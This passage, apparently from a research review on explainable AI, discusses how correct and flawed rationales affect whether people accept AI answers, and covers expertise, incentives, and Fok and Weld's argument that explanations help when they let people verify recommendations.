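Experts can recognise a false step in a rationale and can often judge the answer without the rationale. An expert might therefore accept a right answer despite finding an error in its rationale, while a novice who found the same error would have more reason to reject the answer. The difference in acceptance between right and wrong rationales could be small for experts, who do not need the rationale, and for novices, who do not notice its errors. It might be largest for people in between, although no study has tested this.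 In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues found that people's cognitive style also affected their decisions with different kinds of explanation. In the graph experiment, people who enjoy demanding thinking followed fewer wrong rationales when they saw graphs, but they also rejected more right answers.

The studies differed in time and incentives, but nobody varied these along with the rationale's correctness. Zhu and colleagues' students had a few minutes per problem and earned more for accurate judgements. Park and colleagues paid participants by the hour and asked each about only one situation. Someone who reads dozens of rationales a day, with no reward for finding mistakes, would probably notice fewer errors than either group, so correctness would make less difference to acceptance.

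### Explanations as a way to verify answers

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suggest a reason for such mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's recommendation. They count an explanation as successful if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Most experiments have not met this standard, and Fok and Weld report that the only exceptions used explanations that helped people verify the answer.

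Much of the evidence fits this view. The explanations that helped people with law-school logic questions gave them steps to compare with a short passage, and people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Graphs helped when readers could compare them with a verbal problem and did harm when they could not. New evidence about an answer helped Zhu and colleagues' raters more than a change of style did.

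*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether a rationale lets people assess the logic of advice. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but they did not get better at overriding wrong advice (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). Fok and Weld's account implies that these explanations gave people too little help with verification. That may be true, but the account could explain almost any result if researchers judged verifiability only after seeing whether an explanation had worked. A fair test needs to measure verifiability beforehand, for example by timing how long people take to confirm a right answer and to find the mistake in a wrong one.

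The solutions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment contained steps that a reader could check, but the students could already judge most of the answers. This suggests that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check, so the same text may help one reader and waste another's time.

People can also use an explanation without verifying anything. In Palod and colleagues' exam-problem study, for example, a muddled trace may have made participants suspicious even when they could not find a mistake.

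Checking a rationale is not the same as checking the answer, because a right answer can come with a wrong explanation. A reader may correctly find that the rule about the triangle is false, but 30 cm is still right. Rejecting the answer is often sensible if the reader has no other evidence, since bad rationales usually come with wrong answers outside experiments. Park and colleagues' participants may have reasoned this way when they gave right verdicts less support.

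Readers can accept an answer despite an error in its rationale if the rationale gives them a direct way to test the answer. For example, someone who multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051 can accept those factors even after finding an error in how they were derived. Without such a test, an incorrect rationale can lead readers to reject a right answer, and readers who miss the error may learn something false.
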